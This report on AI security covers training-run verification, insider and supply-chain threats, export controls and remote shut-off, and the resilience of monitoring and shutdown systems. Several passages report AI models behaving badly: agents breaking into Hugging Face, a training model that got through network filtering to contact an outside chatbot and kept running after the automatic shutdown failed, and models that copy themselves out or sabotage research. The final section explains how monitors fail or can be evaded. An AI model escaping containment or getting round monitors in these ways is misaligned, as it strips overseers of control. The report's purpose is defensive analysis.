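*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on how parties that distrust each other could check AI work, describes a procedure in which the inspected company keeps its records and hands over only their hashes. The inspector later picks a random sample of the records, and a secure system that both sides accept repeats that part of the calculation. The inspector receives the result in an agreed form without seeing business secrets. A developer could use a similar procedure to check its own runs.

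Suppose an intruder has altered a share f of the steps in a run, and an inspector repeats n steps chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one altered step is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If an intruder altered 1% of the steps in a run, repeating 300 steps chosen at random gives a 95% chance of detection. If the intruder altered only ten steps in a million, the same 300 repeats give a chance of about 0.3%, and reaching 95% would require repeating roughly 260,000 steps, about a quarter of the run. Small alterations may also escape detection because chips working in parallel can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the check has to tolerate some mismatch.

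A perfect match shows that the recorded program turned the recorded data into the recorded weights, but not that the data was clean or the program sound. If an insider introduced a flaw before anyone took the hash, every rerun will reproduce it.

### Staff

RAND's 2024 advice included storing weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people allowed to use them. Thiergart and colleagues go further and propose sorting staff into five tiers. Vetting ranges from basic background checks in the lowest tier to interviews with the employee and their referees in the highest, and monitoring and contractual restrictions are also stricter in higher tiers. Only top-tier staff may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and they must do so in pairs. Critical operations on the most sensitive models need approval from two people.

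A two-person rule makes sabotage by one person much harder, but it fails if the two collude or if the second approves a change without understanding it. Private employers also cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether company vetting can ever be good enough for level 5. Construction workers and maintenance contractors add to the problem, since a site may have had thousands of them before the first chip arrived.

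AI agents are a newer kind of insider, because developers now use them to write code and run experiments. Thiergart and colleagues count an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as an insider threat. They say many defences against state hackers would also work against such a model, but leave specific measures to a later draft.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sweeps its offices for hidden surveillance devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

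### Chips and other hardware

Someone at a factory, a warehouse or a software supplier can tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI reported that one sabotage method costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. TIME's *Exclusive Report* adds that the consultants had heard of a real attack on one component that would have shut down a whole site for months if it had worked. Gladstone removed the details from the public version, so outsiders cannot check either claim. It is easier to accept the consultants' point that many critical components come mostly or only from China and have waiting lists of several years, so even minor damage can take a long time to repair.

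Buyers can trace who designs, makes and updates each part, inspect deliveries for counterfeits, and avoid relying on a single source. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, so that a hidden flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US Commerce Department map these supply chains and discourage purchases from China. But inspectors can't examine billions of transistors on every chip, and two suppliers may buy the same component from a third.

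Confidential computing reduces the harm a compromised machine can do. The chip keeps data and weights encrypted except inside a protected area, and it gives cryptographic proof of which software is running there before anyone sends it a key. In a report written with a security company now called Irregular, Anthropic describes this as one part of its effort to protect weights. Current chips do not meet level 5 requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the isolation depends partly on the ordinary processor beside them, and manufacturers do not claim that their chips withstand physical attacks. Developers that want better chips have to ask manufacturers years ahead.

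### A data centre for the most sensitive models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for a level 5 site that runs finished models.

Engineers divide the site into compartments with separate jobs, so that an intruder who breaks into the part that receives users' requests cannot reach the weights directly. Data diodes connect the compartments. These devices carry data in only one direction, typically from a light source to a sensor. An intruder cannot get replies back through a diode, which makes it very difficult to control anything on the far side. Users have to send requests and receive answers, so a working site presumably needs a separate one-way path for each.

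Formal verification covers the rules for passing messages between compartments. It proves mathematically that a design obeys a stated rule for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. The proof doesn't cover anything the rule leaves out. If the rule ignores information hidden in the timing of messages, for example, a leak of that kind could remain.

RAND says that builders could start now with proven technology, and recommends detailed designs and prototypes as the next step. It accepts severe limits on use. The site would have few outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so agents there could hardly browse the web freely, and an urgent software fix might have to wait. RAND therefore recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design does little for training, where researchers change the code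 all the time. Its stated aim is to keep models and data secret and unaltered, which would not keep the site running if the power failed.

Even a very secure site has to send out the model's answers, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in them. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, so at 1 megabit a second a thief would need about six months to extract it. But that connection could serve only about 600 users at once, if each received 50 tokens (word fragments) a second at about 4 bytes each. At 100 megabits a second it could serve about 60,000 users, but the theft would take less than two days.

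The same limit conflicts with training across distant sites. For a trillion-parameter run to survive the loss of a building, the sites would need a connection of about 67 gigabits a second, which can carry out a full copy of the weights in four minutes. The draft standard keeps each protected area within one facility and requires anything larger than the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make distributed training infeasible, and ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough. Until then, developers may have to choose whether to protect a training run from missiles or from spies.

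### The field-wide agenda

In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues published *AI Security Priorities*, which ranks AI security proposals using the views of more than 20 experts. They interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored the proposals for importance. Seven other experts rated how difficult each would be. The cost-effectiveness ranking combines importance with the effort needed and how much others are already doing.

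| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National deterrence strategy | Hub of AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | Incident response plans |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | Research on generating secure code | Study of AI systems attacking their own hosts |
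| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
| 7 | Audits of AI companies and systems | AI security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof module for weights | Analysis of AI's effects on society |
| 9 | Formal verification | Standard terminology |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

The deterrence strategy is first in the table but tenth in its chapter heading. Only information sharing and risk management for agents appear in both columns. The most cost-effective items are mostly shared documents and procedures, which are cheap but not enough to stop a state hacker. Gekker and colleagues say that many of the most important items are among the most expensive and complex.

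The rankings are a useful record of expert opinion, but only 14 people scored the items, so neighbouring ones could easily swap places. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits and would gain from several of the recommendations. Its staff also helped to design the interviews and workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The agenda covers AI security in general, and no item in either column is specifically about detecting a sabotaged training run.

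### How exposed developers are, and the price of better security

RAND warned in 2024 that securing AI laboratories against capable states would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. Arnold argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that secure facilities take years to build, while models improve within months.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The ratings come from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said publicly that neither is fully at level 3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed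 Hackers* (2026). In its August risk report, cited in the same article, Anthropic conceded that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. Anthropic called for more investment and cooperation with government. In the replies reported by ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), neither company gave a security level or disputed the rating. Anthropic's admission is good evidence because it goes against the company's interest, so Anthropic at least is very probably exposed to capable states. The evidence that OpenAI is exposed comes mainly from Rosen and the unnamed sources, and the reports give no rating for Google, Meta or Chinese developers.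 None of the reports describes a training run that a state has secretly degraded, but a well-executed attack of that kind might never become public.

Anthropic has since delayed training to improve its defences. In 2025 it had promised extra security before releasing any model that could help a moderately resourced state programme to make chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it would meet a higher standard before training its next models. This pushed the next training run back at least six weeks, to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company has set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and is moving more than 100 additional staff to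 safety and security work. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues, though without a breakdown by severity it is hard to judge how much safer this has made the company.

A six-week delay is a real setback. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If a theft would wipe out that lead, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of theft by at least about 12 to 23 percentage points. The threshold is probably higher, because stolen weights would not give a rival the skills to build the next model. But part of the delay was spent making the models safer, which has its own value.

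Level 5 would cost more. Rosen says companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access to sensitive information, all of which could slow research. Some new sites may never reach Level 5. Edouard Harris, one of the Gladstone consultants, told TIME that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" because nobody can retrofit the necessary security.

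Tighter security also makes it harder for outsiders to see what a developer is doing. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also supports giving them access to companies' internal systems. But each evaluator is another insider the company must vet and monitor, and a developer that doesn't want to be watched could use security as a reason to keep evaluators out.

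## Protection against seizure, remote shut-off and supply cut-off

A government or company with legal or technical power over a data centre can disrupt it without breaking in, by refusing to sell the next chips, closing a cloud account, withholding an update or sending officials to take over the building. Guards and isolated networks do little to prevent this. Owners have to depend less on that government or company, or be able to keep operating without it until a substitute is ready.

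### Export controls

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and a few Dutch, Japanese and American companies make the machines that produce them. Since October 2022 the US government has used that position to limit what China can buy. Its controls cover finished chips, chip-making tools and, since November 2026, computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Congress is close to tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking tools. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, leaders of both houses had agreed by early December to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Match Act would further restrict the tools that foreign suppliers, such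 as the Dutch company ASML, can sell there. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

Nvidia has stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip the US government allowed it to export there. The company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

### China's compute

Eric Xu, the head of the Chinese technology company Huawei, concedes that Chinese AI chips are less powerful than imported ones but says their supply is guaranteed, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. China as a whole is far from having a guaranteed chip supply. IFP estimates that the country can use computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s today and expects 8.8 million in 2027, ServerNews reports. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips. The last two rows of the table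 are based on that share and assume that nearly all the chips Chinese companies rent abroad are American designs.

| Compute available to China (million H100 equivalents) | 2026 | 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Rented in other countries | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Inside China | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| American designs inside China | not given | 2.9 |
| Chinese and other designs | not given | 3.1 |

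IFP wants tighter controls, and its forecast of fast-growing Chinese access supports its case. It was still calling for limits on rented compute when it published the forecast, so the figures probably don't account for the November rule.

**Stockpiling** is the simplest response to a threatened cut-off, because chips that are already installed keep running. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Huawei was still building AI processors from a stock of parts made by TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker. But a stockpile only delays a shortage. To cover one year's growth at IFP's pace, China would need to store the equivalent of 4.2 million H100s, nearly as much computing power as it can use today. Newer chips would soon make the stored ones poor value.

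**Domestic chip-making** is a longer-lasting protection if it works. Xu says Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although the company acknowledges that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. He also says Huawei cannot make enough to meet Chinese demand. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces this year will have less than 4% of the combined computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide. It says the main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

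Software is less of a barrier than it was. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for more than a year and recently released tools to help others do the same. Huawei has also brought forward its next training chip by three quarters, to early 2027.

Factories are harder to replace. China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). The state-run newspaper quotes industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible. SMIC's revenue covers chips of every kind, so it is weak evidence about AI processors. The company's co-chief executive expects a severe shortage of manufacturing capacity in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028.

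Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese toolmaker, says its lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, have processed more than 10 million wafers. These are "dry" machines, which cannot print the finest patterns as efficiently as ASML's immersion and extreme-ultraviolet machines.

Chinese factories therefore still depend on foreign tools and on the engineers who service them. An earlier version of the Match Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The current text only requires them to get US permission, which the US government could refuse.

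**Renting compute abroad** lets Chinese companies use chips they cannot import. Until November, the US government's published advice was that export rules did not cover this service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Since 19 November, a new rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China, or owned by one, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that to about 750 H100s. The rule also covers Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries.

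The threshold is low compared with IFP's estimate of China's rented compute this year, which is more than 1,300 times as high. A company could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of several sites, but the rule adds up capacity across data centres that share workloads. Training one model across all the sites with the method described earlier would link them and put the company over the threshold.

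Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The US government cannot easily inspect a data centre in Malaysia, but it can block the operator from buying more chips. The rule may also be open to challenge in court, because the Commerce Department had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently thinking it needed one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

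**Smuggling** is the hardest source to measure. IFP includes it in its total, but the published figures don't show it separately. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia, over suspected smuggling to China, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate. Nvidia calls the known diversion of chips a "drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has. But Nvidia has an interest in a low estimate, and its comparison leaves out any smuggled chips that haven't been detected.

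A cut-off might also harm Chinese AI less than the gap in chips would lead one to expect. IFP estimates that the US has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but that Chinese models trail American ones by only about six and a half months. It attributes part of this to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes a competitor's. But distilling an American model requires access to it, which the American company can also try to block.

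### What a supplier can switch off

A cloud provider has the most direct control because it keeps the machines in its own buildings and manages the accounts customers use to reach them. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended e-mail and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. India had not joined the sanctions. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

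The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft e-mail account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The case still alarmed European governments, because US sanctions had apparently cut off an official in The Hague from his e-mail.

A chip maker has much less control over a chip it has sold. Modern GPUs run only firmware digitally signed by the maker. Whoever holds the signing key could in principle issue an update that disables the chips, but the owner would have to install it. An owner who refuses all updates avoids that risk but misses security fixes. The maker can also end technical support or stop renewing software licences, which usually causes problems over months.

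### The H20 dispute

The best-known dispute over remote disabling concerned the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. Reuters reported in 2025 that US Representative Bill Foster was preparing a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said Nvidia had already built much of the tracking technology into its chips, and independent experts agreed.

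That summer the US government allowed H20 sales to resume after a ban of several months. PC Gamer reported that China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for outsiders. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. It also demanded documents, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

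Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and never should. He argued that a kill switch would give hackers a single point from which to attack hospitals, air-traffic systems and everyone else who uses the chips. His example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US government promoted in 1993 that gave officials a way to unlock messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber also rejected comparisons with phones that can be wiped remotely, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature.

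Some of these arguments apply only to secret switches. A licence check required by law and known to every buyer would not be a hidden backdoor. But Reber's argument about a single point of failure would still hold, because anyone who stole the signing keys or took over the licensing system could stop chips in many countries at once, including America's allies.

Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 had a kill switch. Nvidia's denial is plausible, because discovery of one would badly damage its sales everywhere, but a buyer cannot examine every circuit to confirm it. Chinese buyers also had good reason to worry about future chips, because American lawmakers were proposing to make Nvidia install such controls. The earlier ban had already convinced Beijing that the supply was unreliable, and officials were pushing companies towards domestic chips before Nvidia received permission to resume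 sales of its more advanced models.

### Locating exported chips

The Chip Security Act would help officials find diverted chips but would not let them turn the chips off. As drafted, it would allow on-site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that signals were the cheapest option, Infobae reports.

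Timing makes such signals hard to fake. Since a round trip over 100 kilometres of fibre takes about a millisecond, a chip that answers within t milliseconds can be no more than

100 × t kilometres

away. If a chip answers a trusted server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from elsewhere, or if the chip never goes online.

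The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says the Nvidia representatives who worked with him on the technical questions told him privately that they could of course meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster sponsors the bill, nothing is in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but the company's later conduct supports his account.

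On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. An open-source, read-only program on each server collects data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest chip generations it can also prove cryptographically that the parts are genuine. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for operators who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

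The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, probably fewer than one of the largest American sites contains. It also fits poorly with Reber's 2025 argument, which defended tools that customers choose for themselves. But it has no off switch, so Nvidia has kept its central promise.

Foster intends to go further next year with a bill under which every advanced chip would have to verify an operating licence before connecting. The effect of a cut-off would then depend on how long each licence lasted. If licences run for L days and chips renew on different dates, the share of chips that has stopped t days after the government refuses renewals is

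t / L.

If renewals stopped, a third of chips on 90-day licences would stop working in the first month, compared with about 8% of those on one-year licences. A short licence gives the US government more power over a smuggler or a hostile state. It also leaves honest customers less time to recover if the licensing system fails, which makes them more likely to look for chips made elsewhere.

### Chip-making machines in Taiwan

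TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, using extreme-ultraviolet machines that only ASML can supply. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable these machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Its unnamed sources said that American officials had raised the matter, and that ASML had then reassured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down.

Nobody outside the companies has seen the remote shut-off tested, and an invader might cut the factory's outside connections before anyone could send the command. Even without it, a captured factory with every machine intact would probably stop within weeks or months, because the machines need frequent servicing, spare parts and specialised materials. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they relied on constant contact with suppliers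 abroad.

This protects against seizure by making the prize worthless. It does nothing for TSMC's customers, who would lose their supply of chips either way.

### Sovereign compute

Governments that rely on American cloud companies want services that would keep running if the US government ordered those companies to stop. Clancy and Naugle define AI sovereignty as how far a nation independently controls its AI, and propose measuring it as the share of a country's total computing power that comes from sovereign sources. They don't settle which sources count, and the choice greatly changes the result. In IFP's forecast for 2027, China's share is 68% if every chip on Chinese soil counts, and at most 35% if American-designed chips are excluded. It would be lower still without foreign memory and chip-making tools.

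American companies have tried to reassure European customers with promises and separate facilities. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. It also said it would keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost in court. In January 2026 Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, staffed by EU residents. Amazon says the staff have their own copy of the source code and that the cloud can run without a connection to the rest of the world.

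These arrangements would probably prevent an overnight shutdown, provided the local staff defied or never received the order. No government has tested them, and the local managers would face conflicting demands from an American parent company and European law. A copy of the code also wouldn't include later security fixes, so if the parent stopped sending them, European engineers would have to maintain one of the world's most complicated software systems themselves.

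Some customers prefer software that no company can withdraw. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source German alternative. Openly published AI models offer the same protection, since nobody can take back weights that a government has already downloaded, but the government would not get newer versions if the developer stopped publishing them.

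The hardware is still foreign in nearly every case. The November rule goes further than earlier controls because it applies to chips already installed. If a data centre in Europe or the Gulf starts to provide more than the permitted computing power to a Chinese company, its operator needs US government authorisation, whoever owns the building. Local owners can decide how to run their servers, but the rule limits which customers they can serve without US approval.

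The rule may also push some countries towards American operators. Companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with an American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. A Malaysian company building an AI data centre in Malaysia therefore faces more obstacles than an American company building one there.

The Gulf states bought capacity at home under similar terms. In November 2025 the US government authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. American companies are also meant to run much of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE gains local jobs and fast connections, but the US government could still stop future chip shipments.

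An owner can reduce its dependence on suppliers before any dispute. WilmerHale recommends that contracts include the right to substitute other suppliers and to test equipment, and that operators replace machines before the maker ends support. The US government can also review foreign investments, including minority stakes that come with a board seat or access to sensitive technical information, which helps prevent a foreign government from gaining influence over a site.

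### Seizure by a host government

A host government can usually find a legal basis to take control of a site on its territory, through nationalisation, emergency powers or laws such as Russia's August decree. For example, on 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. Officials feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe.

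China answered by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packages most of the company's chips. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers needed them, and Honda had to cut production in North America. The Dutch government, which had gained control of Nexperia's headquarters but not the Dongguan factory, suspended its order on 19 November.

A Gulf government that seized an American data centre would have a similar problem. It would hold the buildings and the chips, but the owner could stop sending updates, spare parts and engineers, and the US government could ban further sales. The owner can also keep the model weights, the most valuable part, out of the host's reach by storing them only in encrypted form and keeping the keys in another country. This protection fails if the site holds the unencrypted weights in ordinary memory while it serves users, because police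 who enter a running server hall might copy them.

No Gulf state is publicly reported to have threatened such a seizure, and all of them want more American investment. A seizure would make the most sense during a war, if the government wanted the compute for its own forces, or after a break with the United States. Because the buildings will last for decades, any company planning a gigawatt site there has to consider both possibilities.

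### Compulsion by a home government

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and complete them before other work, but it doesn't transfer ownership. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without authorization from Congress.

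In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, whose contract barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to use any technology it had bought for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Amodei said in a public statement that officials had threatened both to invoke the Act and to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. He called the threats contradictory, since the first treated Claude as essential and the second treated it as a danger, and refused to give in.

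The government chose to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, and the company stood to lose a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

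Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was "illegal and baseless" retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works and had given Anthropic no chance to correct the misunderstanding. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in military work, but it does not cover other agencies.

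The appeals judges accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national-security tasks. The US government had the same worry about dependence that China had over the H20, except that its supplier was domestic. A military has less to fear from its supplier if it runs the model on its own machines and decides when to install new versions.

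No court has decided whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to retrain a model. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that Claude without its restrictions was such a product. The government could have replied that it was ordering the existing product on different contract terms. Anthropic had other customers and enough money for a long lawsuit, which made refusal easier. A small developer that earned most of its revenue from the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse.

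### The first day and the first year

The hedges differ most in how long they last. If every foreign supplier cut China off at the end of 2027, China would lose the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that IFP forecasts it will be renting, about a third of its compute, as soon as the providers complied. The 2.9 million H100 equivalents in American-designed chips inside China would keep running. If a tenth of them failed beyond repair in the following year, China would lose about 0.3 million. The chips it could no longer add would be a larger loss, since IFP expects China's compute to grow by 4.2 million H100 equivalents in 2027 alone.

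| Hedge | What stops on the day | What stops within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled foreign chips | Nothing | Growth, once the stock runs out |
| Domestic chips | Nothing | Some production, if foreign memory or tool servicing ends |
| Compute rented abroad | Everything, once the provider complies | Remains lost unless another provider steps in |
| Smuggled chips | Nothing, unless chips need operating licences | New supply, if tracking works |
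| Sovereign cloud run by an American company | Probably nothing, if local staff keep working | Security fixes, new features and new chips |
| Local cloud with open software and American chips | Nothing | Firmware fixes and expansion |
| Downloaded open model on local machines | Nothing | Access to newer versions |
| Weights and keys kept outside the host country | Service from the seized site | Nothing more, if the owner finds another site |

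## Keeping monitoring and shutdown systems working under attack

Operating licences and location checks for exported chips, like the monitors that developers use on their own models, work only while somebody can run the systems behind them. Oversight requires that something observes the AI, that the observation reaches a person or program with authority to act, and that the shutdown control works when someone uses it. An attack, a power cut or a software fault can stop any of these steps from working while the AI keeps running.

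### A developer's monitors and stop controls

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some use of its frontier models in research clusters, including runs that could execute code. Under rules it announced in August, automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference computing that it watches, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

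On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In all, it took nearly three hours to stop the run, and the rules allow one.

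It is unclear why nobody stopped the run sooner. Staff may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. A cheap, separate sensor that confirms the result would guard against that mistake. Chips in a training run draw a lot of power, so a meter on the racks would show within moments whether they had stopped. The manual control should also have its own login and network connection, because a fault that blocks the automatic shutdown could otherwise block the manual one too.

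Monitors can share a weakness. OpenAI's monitors look partly at a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before acting. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this text doesn't always reflect what the model is doing, according to Fortune. A second monitor that checks only actions, such as files changed and connections opened, is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

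### OpenAI's pause in September

After the failed shutdown, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models without a government order. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration errors in OpenAI's own services, and some of them reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It planned to start a new training run rather than resume the one that had caused the incident.

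The episode shows that a leading developer can voluntarily halt its most valuable work, at least briefly. But OpenAI also decided by itself when it was safe to restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety evaluators, reported that a pilot review they did earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

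In August, OpenAI claimed "universal monitoring" for all uses of its Astra model as an agent, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI tightens controls*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The weaknesses may predate that system. Even so, a developer's own claim is weak evidence that its monitors cover everything.

### Stopping or carrying on when a monitor fails

A system that loses its monitor can carry on, which engineers call failing open, or stop, which they call failing closed. Let C be the cost of stopping until the monitor is back, H the harm an incident would do in the meantime, and q the chance of such an incident. Stopping is cheaper on average when

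q × H > C, or q > C ÷ H.

Suppose a training cluster has 100,000 chips that would each cost $2 an hour to rent. Stopping it for an hour wastes about $200,000. If an unwatched model could do $100 million of damage, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of that happening within the hour is above 0.2%. Training restarts from a checkpoint a few minutes old, so little work is lost. Stopping a service that hospitals use is harder to justify, because it could itself do serious harm.

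A partial stop is often the best compromise. OpenAI's suspension covered tool use, which lets a model act on other systems, but not text-only use.

If an AI system keeps running when its monitor fails (fails open), someone who wants it to run unobserved has reason to attack the monitor, and if it stops (fails closed), so does someone who wants to halt a rival's work. The owner can guard against both attacks by installing several monitors and stopping the system only when too few still work. If one monitor is not working 1% of the time, a fail-closed system that depends on it stops for about 88 hours a year. With two independent monitors and a rule to stop only when both fail, that falls to about 53 minutes.

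Independence matters more than the number of monitors. If two monitors each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. If they share a power supply that is down 0.5% of the time, both are down for at least 43 hours a year, about 50 times as long. Separate batteries and communication lines therefore improve reliability more than a third monitor on the same circuit.

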